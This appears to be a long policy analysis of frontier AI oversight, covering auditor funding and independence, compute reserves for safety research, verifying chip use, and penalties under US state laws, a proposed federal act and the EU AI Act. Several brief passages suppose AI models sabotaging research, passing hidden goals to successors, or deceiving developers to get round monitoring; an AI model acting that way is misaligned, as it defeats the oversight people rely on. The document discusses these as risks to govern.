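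Philanthropy can provide a lot of money relative to the cost of audits. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, enough to pay for annual AAL-2 audits of twelve developers for nearly six years at $1 million per audit. But METR needs the money for research, incident investigations and much other work. Donors can also lose interest, and companies with revenue in the tens of billions of dollars have little need for charity to fund their safety checks.

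An evaluator that refuses payment from a company still isn't fully independent, because it needs the company's cooperation. METR uses large amounts of free model access from developers, and Bot Mutiny reported that METR had acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that loses access to the leading developers loses much of its purpose, just as a commercial auditor does when it loses its clients.

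Personal ties also raise doubts about evaluators' independence. Curi reported in September that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the top companies. Critics have pointed to links between people at METR and those companies, and to their links with effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation's new director, and an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the foundation's board after the investigation ended.

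Similar ties affected the Anthropic assessment. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic during that period, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that the rules for financial accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff from auditing Anthropic.

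METR's published work gives some reason to think these ties have not made it timid. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey that, because of its sample size and wording, provided little evidence about the overall risk. But a friendly auditor might still criticise a developer's methods harshly while trusting its motives too much, and readers can't tell from published criticism which questions went unasked.

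Brundage suggested to Kahn that business customers, investors and insurers might also demand audits. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, has donated to AVERI. An insurer has a strong reason to want an accurate report, because it may have to pay for losses caused by a problem the auditor missed. But that reason doesn't extend to losses above the policy limit. An insurer that covers up to $1 billion of losses would pay the same for a disaster that cost $14 trillion as for one that cost $1 billion.

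A compulsory levy on developers would come closest to the system in Gujarat. Suppose a public body used the levy to buy twelve AAL-2 audits at $1.5 million each, repeat a fifth of the work for another $3.6 million, and employ 50 people at $400,000 each to assign auditors and review their reports. The twelve companies would together pay about $42 million a year, or 0.06% of one year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Whoever controlled that body could also put pressure on the auditors, so its independence would need protection.

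### Finding enough auditors

Most people who could audit a frontier developer are people the developers want to hire. At AVERI's cost per person, AAL-2 audits of twelve companies would require about 26 full-time staff. Continuous audits at $5 million per company would require about 130, which is more than a third of the number of full-time safety staff Olson counted at four developers. Kahn reported that few people have the mix of technical and governance skills needed for this work, and that the companies often hire away those who do.

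Brundage's solution is to build mixed teams, for example from an accounting firm, a computer security testing company, an AI safety nonprofit and a university. This should work well for records and security, which accountants and security testers already know how to examine. It would help less with the hardest questions about a model's behaviour, because too few people understand frontier models from the inside.

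Rules that protect independence can make the shortage of auditors worse. If auditors had to wait two years before joining a developer, fewer talented people would become auditors, and a similar wait for developers' employees who wanted to become auditors would exclude those with the most recent experience. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. A workable compromise would be to let former employees audit any developer except the one they had left, as long as they had sold their shares in their former employer.

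Existing tests also need improvement, whoever runs them. Eric Syphard, the head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations focus too much on performance and fail to measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary. Training more people to run such tests would produce more reports but would not necessarily find more dangers.

Auditors must protect what they learn, which is a heavy burden for a small organisation. In February, METR (2026) explained that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by code names. Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach internal data in May. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

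An auditor that holds secrets from five developers may be a more attractive target than any one of them. If it needed SL3 protection, which is meant to stop crime syndicates and disgruntled employees, the cost could exceed its income from audits. The $50 million a year assumed earlier for a large developer would be several times the fees for AAL-2 audits of the whole industry, although a small organisation should need much less. METR's team at Anthropic reduces the problem by working on the company's own equipment. But a company can usually see which files people open on its computers, so it may learn what the auditors suspect before they report it.

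## Could developers be made to reserve computing power for safety?

A government could probably make developers within its borders set aside compute for safety research, but it would struggle to check that they used it for that purpose. Meters and invoices can show how many chips a company used and roughly what kind of work they did, but not whether an experiment was meant to make a model safer or more capable. One proposal would avoid this problem by requiring the company to publish the work. A reserve of 5% would be little more than Anthropic already seems to devote to safety. Much larger reserves, combined with a limit on research, could delay new models by a year or more, which might give foreign rivals time to catch up.

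### Four limits on research

In August 2026, soon after employees of frontier developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper suggests several rules that the US government could impose, which the group describes as tentative.

| Rule | What the developer must do | What an inspector must find out | Main weakness |
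|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum external inference, for example 70% | Use that share of its compute to run models for outside customers | Whether the customers' work is genuine | Much of the delay comes early, when models are less dangerous |
| Minimum published safety research, starting near 5% and perhaps rising to 25% | Use that share for safety research and publish it | Whether the company published everything it should have | Researchers may avoid using the company's best methods |
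| Age limit on models, for example nine months | Use only models at least that old for AI research | Whether a newer model helped with the research | Exemptions for testing and safety work create loopholes |
| Ceiling on assessed risk, about 1% a month | Keep the estimated chance of catastrophe below the ceiling | How dangerous the company's plans are | Companies and governments can put pressure on the assessors |

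A minimum share for external inference lets companies keep earning money while they do less research. The example developer from the earlier budget spends $10 billion a year on inference for customers and $15 billion on research compute, so customers get 40% of its compute. To reach 70%, it would have to move another $7.5 billion of compute to them. If it also used 25% of its total compute for safety research, it would have $1.25 billion left for capability research, compared with about $14 billion before. It might have to cut its prices to sell that much more inference, or leave some chips idle. A 100% minimum would stop training altogether, which the AI Futures Project suggests as an emergency stopgap.

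Under the age limit, a company could sell a new model as soon as it was finished, but could not use it to help build the next one for nine months. The delay would give the public time to discover the model's faults before it could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor. If AI turns out to speed up research only slightly, the rule would cost companies very little.

Under the risk ceiling, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how dangerous each company's plans were over a coming period. A company could stay under the ceiling by slowing down, but also by improving its monitoring or withdrawing a model that had misbehaved, measures for which the other rules give no credit. However, the assessments would be subjective, so a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. That would be harder with a compute share that applied equally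 to everyone.

The figure of 1% a month comes from a worked example with three companies. If each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every month for 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42%. This is close to the 40% risk that the AI Futures Project thinks might remain under good regulation, compared with 75% at full speed. But if the rule stretched the same development over 30 months, three companies at the 1% ceiling would run a combined risk of about 60%, so a monthly ceiling also needs a limit on total risk.

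A government might also promise that the ceiling would not delay companies for too long. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that the government can guarantee both the ceiling and a limit on the delay only if it knows that safety research is productive enough. Suppose a new model would carry a risk of 4% a month, and the ceiling is 1%. Safety research must then halve the risk twice. If each halving takes five months, the company waits ten months, but if each takes ten, it waits 20. In the second case, a government that had promised a delay of no more than a year would have to either break that promise or let the model exceed the ceiling.

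### Publishing instead of judging

To enforce a minimum share of computing power for safety research, a regulator would normally have to decide which research counts. This is hard because the company knows far more than the regulator about each experiment, and much research improves both safety and capability. Requiring the company to publish the research it does on the reserved chips would make it less important to classify research correctly. If the company used those chips for capability research, it would pay the full cost and share the results with all its competitors. It would gain more by using them for safety research and doing its capability research privately on its other chips.

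By default, the company would have to publish the results and code from all work done on the reserved chips. The regulator could approve some exceptions in advance, such as code that would reveal how a model is built. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more, but the auditors would see the full records and make sure that any advance in capability was published. The AI Futures Project proposes starting with about 5% of compute, a share small enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The government could raise the share towards 25% once the rule was producing useful safety research.

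A 5% reserve would not be a big change for Anthropic. The company estimated that 6% of its research compute went to safety. If research and development used 73% of its total compute, as its accounts suggest, safety's share of the total was about 4.4%. A 5% reserve would therefore mainly affect how much of its safety work Anthropic publishes. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, a 5% reserve would be worth about $900 million a year and a 25% reserve about $4.5 billion.

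Requiring companies to publish their safety research could make it less relevant. An experiment on a company's newest model, using its latest training code, may be the best way to learn about that model's dangers, but publishing it may also reveal methods that competitors would like to copy. The company might therefore use an older or simpler model, and the findings might not apply to the new one. Letting companies withhold more would make the experiments more useful, but it would also make it easier to hide capability research among them.

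Publication also doesn't guarantee good research. A company could fill its quota by running the same tests thousands of times on its largest model. Outsiders would notice, and the company might be embarrassed, but it would have followed the rule. The AI Futures Project considers another version of the reserve, in which companies could keep their research private. Auditors would check that the work was about safety and estimate how much the company could gain from any advances in capability. This would protect secrets, but the auditors would have to make the judgements that publication was meant to avoid.

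A METR employee writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues for going much further and publishing all AI research. Outsiders could then check directly whether a company was following a rule. Researchers at competing companies would be especially good at spotting violations and would have a strong incentive to report them. METR's pilot assessment of four developers relied on questionnaires instead. METR had to justify each question in advance, and the companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of the employee compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking its manager whether any doors might be unlocked.

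Full publication would wipe out much of the companies' most valuable intellectual property and, as the Planned Obsolescence essay acknowledges, a large part of the US lead over China. Neither the companies nor the US government is likely to accept that outside an international agreement. Publishing only the safety research would give away less, but foreign developers could still read it.

### How much would a reserve slow research?

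Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled what happens when a regulator moves compute between uses. A developer divides its compute among capability research (x), safety research (s) and inference for customers (i), so that

x + s + i = 1

If K is the company's total compute, the pace of capability research is proportional to

(xK)^ε

The exponent ε measures how strongly the pace of research responds to compute. With ε at ½, a company needs four times the compute to double that pace. More capable models also speed up the research, and the company's total compute doubles every six months.

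The company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. With that split, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. If a regulator cuts the capability research share from 50% to 25%, the pace falls to (25/50)^½, or about 71%, of what it was, and the company finishes 4.1 months later. The delay would be 7.5 months if the company's compute weren't growing. Growth shortens the delay because the slowed company has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

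If all the freed compute goes to safety, safety's share of compute rises sixfold, from 5% to 30%, but the company learns about safety only 1.7 times as fast. This is because Gan assumes that half of what a company normally learns about safety needs no reserved compute, such as what it learns from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share.

The last row of the table applies the same formulas to the larger minimum shares that the AI Futures Project suggests.

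| Research / safety / customers | Pace of capability research | Speed of safety learning | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 5% / 45% | 100% | 1.0 | 18 months |
| 25% / 30% / 45% | 71% | 1.7 | 22 months |
| 5% / 25% / 70% | 32% | 1.6 | 33 months |

Cutting the compute for capability research by nine-tenths therefore slows that research by only about two-thirds. The slowdown may be smaller still, because some safety research also improves capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that this benefit would equal that of another 5% of compute for capability research. In that case the company would take about 28 months to finish, a delay of ten months instead of 15. If a rival needed about a year to catch up, it could do so during the 15-month delay but not the ten-month one.

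### Who should give up the compute?

Extra compute for safety can come from customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two by how much each reduces the danger per unit of service that customers lose. In his main case, customers can lose up to 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

Taking compute for safety work from customers gives them less service now but does not delay new models. Taking it from research gives the company more time to learn about safety before each new capability arrives, but customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed when the research is finished. The wait for those chips matters more if customers could use them as soon as they are freed. The safety compute should therefore come only from customers' share if they could use more than 63.5% of the company's compute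 once the research is finished. Otherwise, some of it should come from research too.

The answer changes if research already takes a large share of the compute, because taking one percentage point from it then causes less delay. Above a research share of about 64%, the compute for safety should come from capability research, however many chips customers could use. Anthropic's figure is at least 73%, so Gan concludes the company should slow its research. That is probably right within the model, though the 73% also includes free users and the company's internal use of its models, so the true research share could be below 64%.

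The best schedule that customers pay for reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The company starts by devoting more than a third of its compute to safety, then reduces that share to 5% by the halfway point. The share starts high because early safety research helps at every later stage and customers lose less while models are still relatively weak. A constant safety share of 14.8% costs customers the same but reduces the 75% risk only to 58%.

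These are results for an imagined scenario. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and the 25% comes from a group of forecasters. The AI Futures Project also judged that good regulation could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match this. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well and can't be used as evidence that it does. In a version where safety research is only a quarter as productive, full-speed development carries a 98% risk, and a constant safety share of 14.5% reduces it to 97%. The comparison between customers and research is more reliable, because the break-even point stays at 63.5% whether the original risk is 75% or 25%.

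### Checking how the chips are used

An inspector first needs to know how much compute the company has, since a company could appear to meet any required percentage by leaving some of its chips out of the total. This is easier to check when the developer rents its compute, because the inspector can compare the developer's figures with its providers' invoices, which the developer can't easily alter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some frontier developers mainly use other companies' cloud capacity.

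Cloud records are less helpful for a company like Google, which runs its own data centres. A developer could also hire a provider that the inspector doesn't know about, or have a partner do the work. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so there was plenty to rent elsewhere. Some cloud providers have also invested in the developers they serve, which gives them a reason not to look too closely.

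Next, the inspector needs to know what the chips were doing. Training and inference use power and memory differently, so a meter can often distinguish them without reading anyone's data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes software that could use such patterns to look for forbidden experiments. But AI agents that do research also run on inference, and their meter readings may look much like those from customers' work. The inspector would therefore have to compare chip use with customers' bills. If a company claims 700,000 chip-hours of external inference but billed customers for only 500,000, it must explain the other 200,000.

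A developer could disguise research as customer use even if the customer's bill were genuine. It could pay a friendly company to produce training data with the developer's models, then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or to train on data from their customers. Auditors would have to enforce these bans too, and the bans would rule out some ordinary ways of improving a product.

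Only people or AI systems that can read the code and research plans can judge what an experiment is for. Auditors working inside the company could do this, perhaps with an AI system that reads all its code and reports only suspected violations. Scher warns that inspectors would need to be sure that the system saw everything and that nobody had tricked it. An auditor would also need better records than companies seem to keep. According to Gan, Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Its 6% estimate relied on rough labels, and no outsider has verified it.

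Employees may know that a project described as safety research is really about capabilities. Scher suggests asking at least five people from different divisions to sign statements that their company is following the rules, and rewarding those who report violations. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The same formula would work less well with small fines, because even 30% of a $1 million fine is $300,000, which many AI researchers could lose in a few months if they were fired. There will also be fewer potential whistleblowers as AI agents take over more of the research.

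Some important research uses too few chips for an inspector to detect. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight high-end chips for about half of the new methods used in two AI models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Such experiments would hardly change a company's compute shares, but they could still speed up its progress. But many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so a company would eventually have to test them on enough chips for an inspector to notice.

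Despite these problems, a single country may still be able to enforce a compute rule. The Institute for Progress thinks the threat of legal action may be enough without any new technology, because a company with thousands of employees and large contracts would find it hard to hide a major violation. Governments that don't trust one another would need stronger evidence. Engineers are working on chips that can prove what they have run, and on ways to rerun a small sample of a data centre's work without revealing the rest. But the Institute for Progress counts barely 50 people worldwide working on such technology, and a good cluster of chips for testing it might cost tens of millions of dollars.

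### Rivals abroad

A compute rule in the United States would not bind developers in China. The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers make much of their progress by learning from American models and methods, and they would have less and less left to copy.

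The same calculation leaves little time for a rule that slows American companies a lot, though security can change the result in either direction. If thieves can copy a new American model soon after it is finished, the United States gains very little by racing ahead and might even lengthen its lead by taking time to improve security. A company that moves slowly with poor security could still lose its lead.

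Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that some domestic rules could make the world less safe if a foreign rival keeps racing. In his model, both a monthly risk ceiling and an age limit on models reduce the leading country's own risk of catastrophe but increase the world's. They slow the leader most in the later stages, when its rival can catch up and build very capable AI with less care. Minimum compute shares spread the delay more evenly. The AI Futures Project considers this a weakness, because it would rather have the extra time in the later stages, when AI is more dangerous and can also help more with safety research. Which rule is better depends on whether the rival also slows down.

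An agreement between the two countries would avoid this problem, but each would have to detect cheating in time to respond. In one example, Gan gives a country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught in time is below (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even if it would miss most violations.

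However, the time available to catch a cheat shrinks during a pause, because both countries keep installing chips. If the country that is behind started cheating on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. After a year's pause it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Monitoring must therefore become more intensive, and by the 19th month it costs more than either country gains from the agreement. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never agree if it cost twice as much. Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, but the result raises doubts about the AI Futures Project's own plan for an international agreement, which includes a five-year pause.

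Inspectors would also have to check the computing power that developers use abroad. The Institute for Progress reports the White House's claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its best model on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. If so, an inspection of data centres in China would have missed those chips. But if Chinese developers depend on rented American chips, the United States can get some information from the companies that rent them out, and could restrict access to the chips.

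### A limit that waits for the danger

The Institute for Progress proposes preparing for a compute rule without imposing one yet. The government and the companies would first agree which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and at what level of capability. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from the risky research to safety work, to stronger defences for society, or to serving customers. Other research could continue, and AI might still improve much faster than it does today. The Institute for Progress does not think the evidence so far justifies this step.

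An immediate 25% reserve would tie up about $4.5 billion of compute a year at a company like Anthropic, while a conditional rule would require only planning and record-keeping until the danger appeared. The conditional rule might also win support from people who doubt that AI will ever speed up research dramatically, since it would never apply if they are right.

But somebody has to notice when a company crosses the threshold. Anthropic announced its dramatic acceleration nearly four months after the point at which METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. If a company's research moves twice as fast as before, a four-month delay allows progress that would previously have taken eight months.

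Companies would also need practice before they could move a quarter of their compute at short notice. They would have to label each job, give auditors access and find enough good safety projects. The AI Futures Project recommends trying out a safety reserve of 5–20% now, partly to develop these routines. A pilot at the lower end would fit well with the Institute for Progress's approach. It would cost a developer like Anthropic little more than it already spends, and the company and the government would learn, before they needed a larger reserve, whether they could make one work.

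## What can the law compel, and do the penalties deter?

Laws can make frontier developers publish their safety protocols, follow them and report serious incidents, and from 2028 Illinois will make them hire an auditor every year. None of the US state laws lets an official stop a release, but the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. California's maximum fine is $1 million. A developer that takes in $16.8 billion a quarter, about what Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026, makes that much in roughly eight minutes. The European Union's maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, would cost the same developer about $2 billion, which could deter it from breaking the law if it expected to get caught.

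### Four laws compared

California's governor signed the first US law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The EU also regulates general-purpose AI models, with the strictest rules for the most capable ones.

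| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model | The same, and register with the state | The same, and register with the state | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks and secure them |
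| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the Commission can test models itself |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency | The Commission's AI Office |
| Who seeks or imposes fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | The Commission |
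| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws share most of their wording. SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including security, internal use of models and the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous. The company decides what to promise on each. If it finds one of its own rules too expensive, it can legally weaken the rule as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days.

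Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a model, or a theft of its weights, only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. An analysis by the California Legislature lists this requirement of death or injury among the changes that narrowed the bill. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under SB 53. The main exception to the injury requirement is for a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York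 and Illinois set shorter reporting deadlines than California but kept the same definition of an incident.

Illinois went further by requiring audits, a duty with "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have experience of frontier safety, and bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer did what the law and the developer's own framework require, but need not judge whether the framework is strict enough.

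The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates a specialised office to receive reports and write rules, and makes large developers share the office's costs. A developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

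The European Commission relies less on companies' voluntary promises. It alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to dangerous ones, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. This makes it harder to escape punishment by hiding evidence.

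### What Congress might add

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, so federal rules consist mainly of voluntary commitments, such as the White House accord of September 2026, and laws that also apply to other businesses. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the National Law Review reported. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them by passing a federal law (pre-emption).

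In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that combined federal rules with pre-emption. It would have suspended state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers. Labour unions and consumer advocates also objected (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In July, Obernolte introduced a shorter bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It had five original cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

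The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets duties according to a developer's size over the previous three years.

| Developer | Size over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any size, if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a framework; register; hire a compliance auditor each year |
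| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment |

The verification organisation would have a harder job than the Illinois auditor, because it would have to judge whether the company's precautions are adequate. It would report at least every six months, to the company and the Department of Commerce at the same time, so managers could not soften the report before officials saw it. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problem, and the organisation would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

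The bill treats precautions as "adequate" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. At the US government's value of $14.2 million per life, a model with a 1% chance of killing a million people has an expected harm of $142 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $200 billion. It would pass even if the company had refused to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that would halve the risk and so prevent $71 billion of expected harm. A better test would be whether each further precaution is worth its cost.

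The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it. This is a much stronger power than any state has. Unlike the state laws, the bill would count any loss of control over a frontier model as a serious incident, even if no one was hurt.

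The bill would give the government 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verification organisation. If the bill became law in January 2027, they might not have to hire one until the second half of 2028. Officials could raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

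Anthropic (2026) suggested a threshold ten times lower in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, and said that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually work better. It wants developers to publish a risk report every six months and let an independent evaluator publish a review of it. Fines would rise with repeated violations and global revenue.

Anthropic's document also sets out ways to block unsafe models. An agency could forbid a company to deploy further models if it had not completed its reports, had hired an unqualified evaluator or had denied the evaluator enough time or access. It could do the same if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court first, or forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk. The second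 limit would leave the public dependent on the evaluator, because officials who disagreed with a lenient report could do nothing about it. Anthropic's remedies concern deployment, so they would give an agency less control over dangerous work inside a company than the FRONTIER Act would.

OpenAI also favours a single national standard. Unlike some other supporters of federal law, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the New York act, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Anthropic wants Congress to override state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strong as its own proposals.

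### When does a fine deter?

A fine deters a company that cares only about profit if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from the breach. The table shows the expected penalty at different chances of punishment for a developer with revenue of $16.8 billion a quarter, or $67.2 billion a year. The proposed federal fine is $1 million for each day a violation continues.

| Largest fine | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
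|---|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | $0.9 million |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation: $3 million | $0.3 million | $1.5 million | $2.7 million |
| FRONTIER Act, violation lasting 90 days: $90 million | $9 million | $45 million | $81 million |
| EU: 3% of turnover, about $2.02 billion | $202 million | $1.01 billion | $1.81 billion |

The state fines would be too small to deter developers even if punishment were certain. A thorough audit might cost a developer $6 million, including its employees' time. If the developer refused to hire an auditor, Illinois would easily find out, because the developer would have no report to publish. But even if a court counted the missing audit and the missing report as separate violations, the maximum fine would be $4 million in the first year, so the developer would still save $2 million.

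The European fine could deter much larger breaches. To deter a developer from dropping the $600 million of monitoring in the middle safety budget, the chance of the full fine would have to be at least 30%. In the earlier example of two competing companies, each gains $1.5 billion a year by cutting its safety programme, so the chance would have to exceed 74%.

These percentages are optimistic because they assume the maximum fine, 3% of turnover. If the Commission imposed a tenth of that, the fine would be $202 million, less than the developer would save by dropping the monitoring, even if punishment were certain. The European Commission's *Article 101* also bases the maximum on turnover in the preceding financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. If the developer's revenue had tripled in a year, the largest possible fine would be $672 million, and the chance of punishment would have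 to be at least 89% to make dropping the monitoring unprofitable.

State legislators once considered much larger penalties. An earlier California bill would have tied fines to the cost of the computing involved, up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum fines would be $100 million and $300 million. The legislature cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. The sponsors also removed compulsory audits that would have begun in 2030, to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly. New York also cut its maximum fines to a tenth of the original amounts, which were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A column in the New York Law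 Journal (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest" and said that the governor had pressed hard for lower penalties.

The original figures would not have changed the result much, because the developer in the example earns $30 million in about four hours. How a court counts violations could matter more. SB 53 allows $1 million "per violation" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*), but does not specify whether a company that skips a promised test for 100 days has committed one violation or 100. The FRONTIER Act would settle this by counting each day as a separate violation.

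Companies also have reasons to obey that this calculation leaves out. Suppose a proven violation would drive away customers worth 1% of the developer's annual sales, or $672 million. At a 50% chance of discovery, the expected loss of sales is $336 million, and California's fine adds only $0.5 million to that. The state laws may therefore deter companies mainly by making violations public and legally protecting employees who report them, which works only if customers care about the violation.

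### Stronger levers than a fine

Stopping a release can hurt a developer much more than fining it. On the lower of the earlier estimates, a month's delay costs a large developer about $310 million in sales, or 310 times California's maximum fine. If a developer needs approval to sell a model, it also cannot profit from the model before the regulator checks for violations. But blocking a safe model deprives the public of the model's benefits, and blocking sales does not prevent accidents during internal testing.

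An order to stop needs its own penalty. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that defied an emergency order would owe up to $10 million a day. The lower estimate of lost sales is also about $10 million a day, so the fine alone might barely outweigh the benefit of continuing. For that reason, the bill also lets a court issue an injunction and makes wilful disobedience a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

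The threat of prison affects executives personally, whereas all the shareholders bear the loss from a company fine. If a chief executive owns 2% of a company and the Commission fines it $2 billion, his share of the loss is $40 million, which he may easily recover if an early release raises the share price. However, to imprison him, prosecutors would have to prove that he broke the order deliberately, and the criminal penalty would not apply to an executive who ignored his own safety staff before any order existed. Anthropic's proposals include a named officer responsible for the safety framework and a yearly certificate of compliance, which would at least make it harder for managers to claim that somebody else was in charge. Such rules may also make some managers reluctant to put their doubts in writing.

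Liability for damage spares officials from deciding in advance which precautions are worthwhile. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident by half a percentage point. It prevents $250 million of expected damage a year, so a company that had to compensate every victim in full would buy it. But if victims could recover only 30% of their losses on average, the safeguard would save the company only $75 million a year, and the company would not buy it. Victims of an AI-assisted attack might have trouble proving that the model made a difference, and New York's law expressly lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible.

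Liability also weakens as the damage grows, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. It is most useful for accidents that are expensive but would not bankrupt the company. The state laws leave victims' existing rights in place, though New York and Illinois give them no new right to sue. The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed verification organisations from almost all claims over disasters involving models they had assessed. That might attract more firms to the work, but the main penalty for a careless assessment would then be losing the licence.

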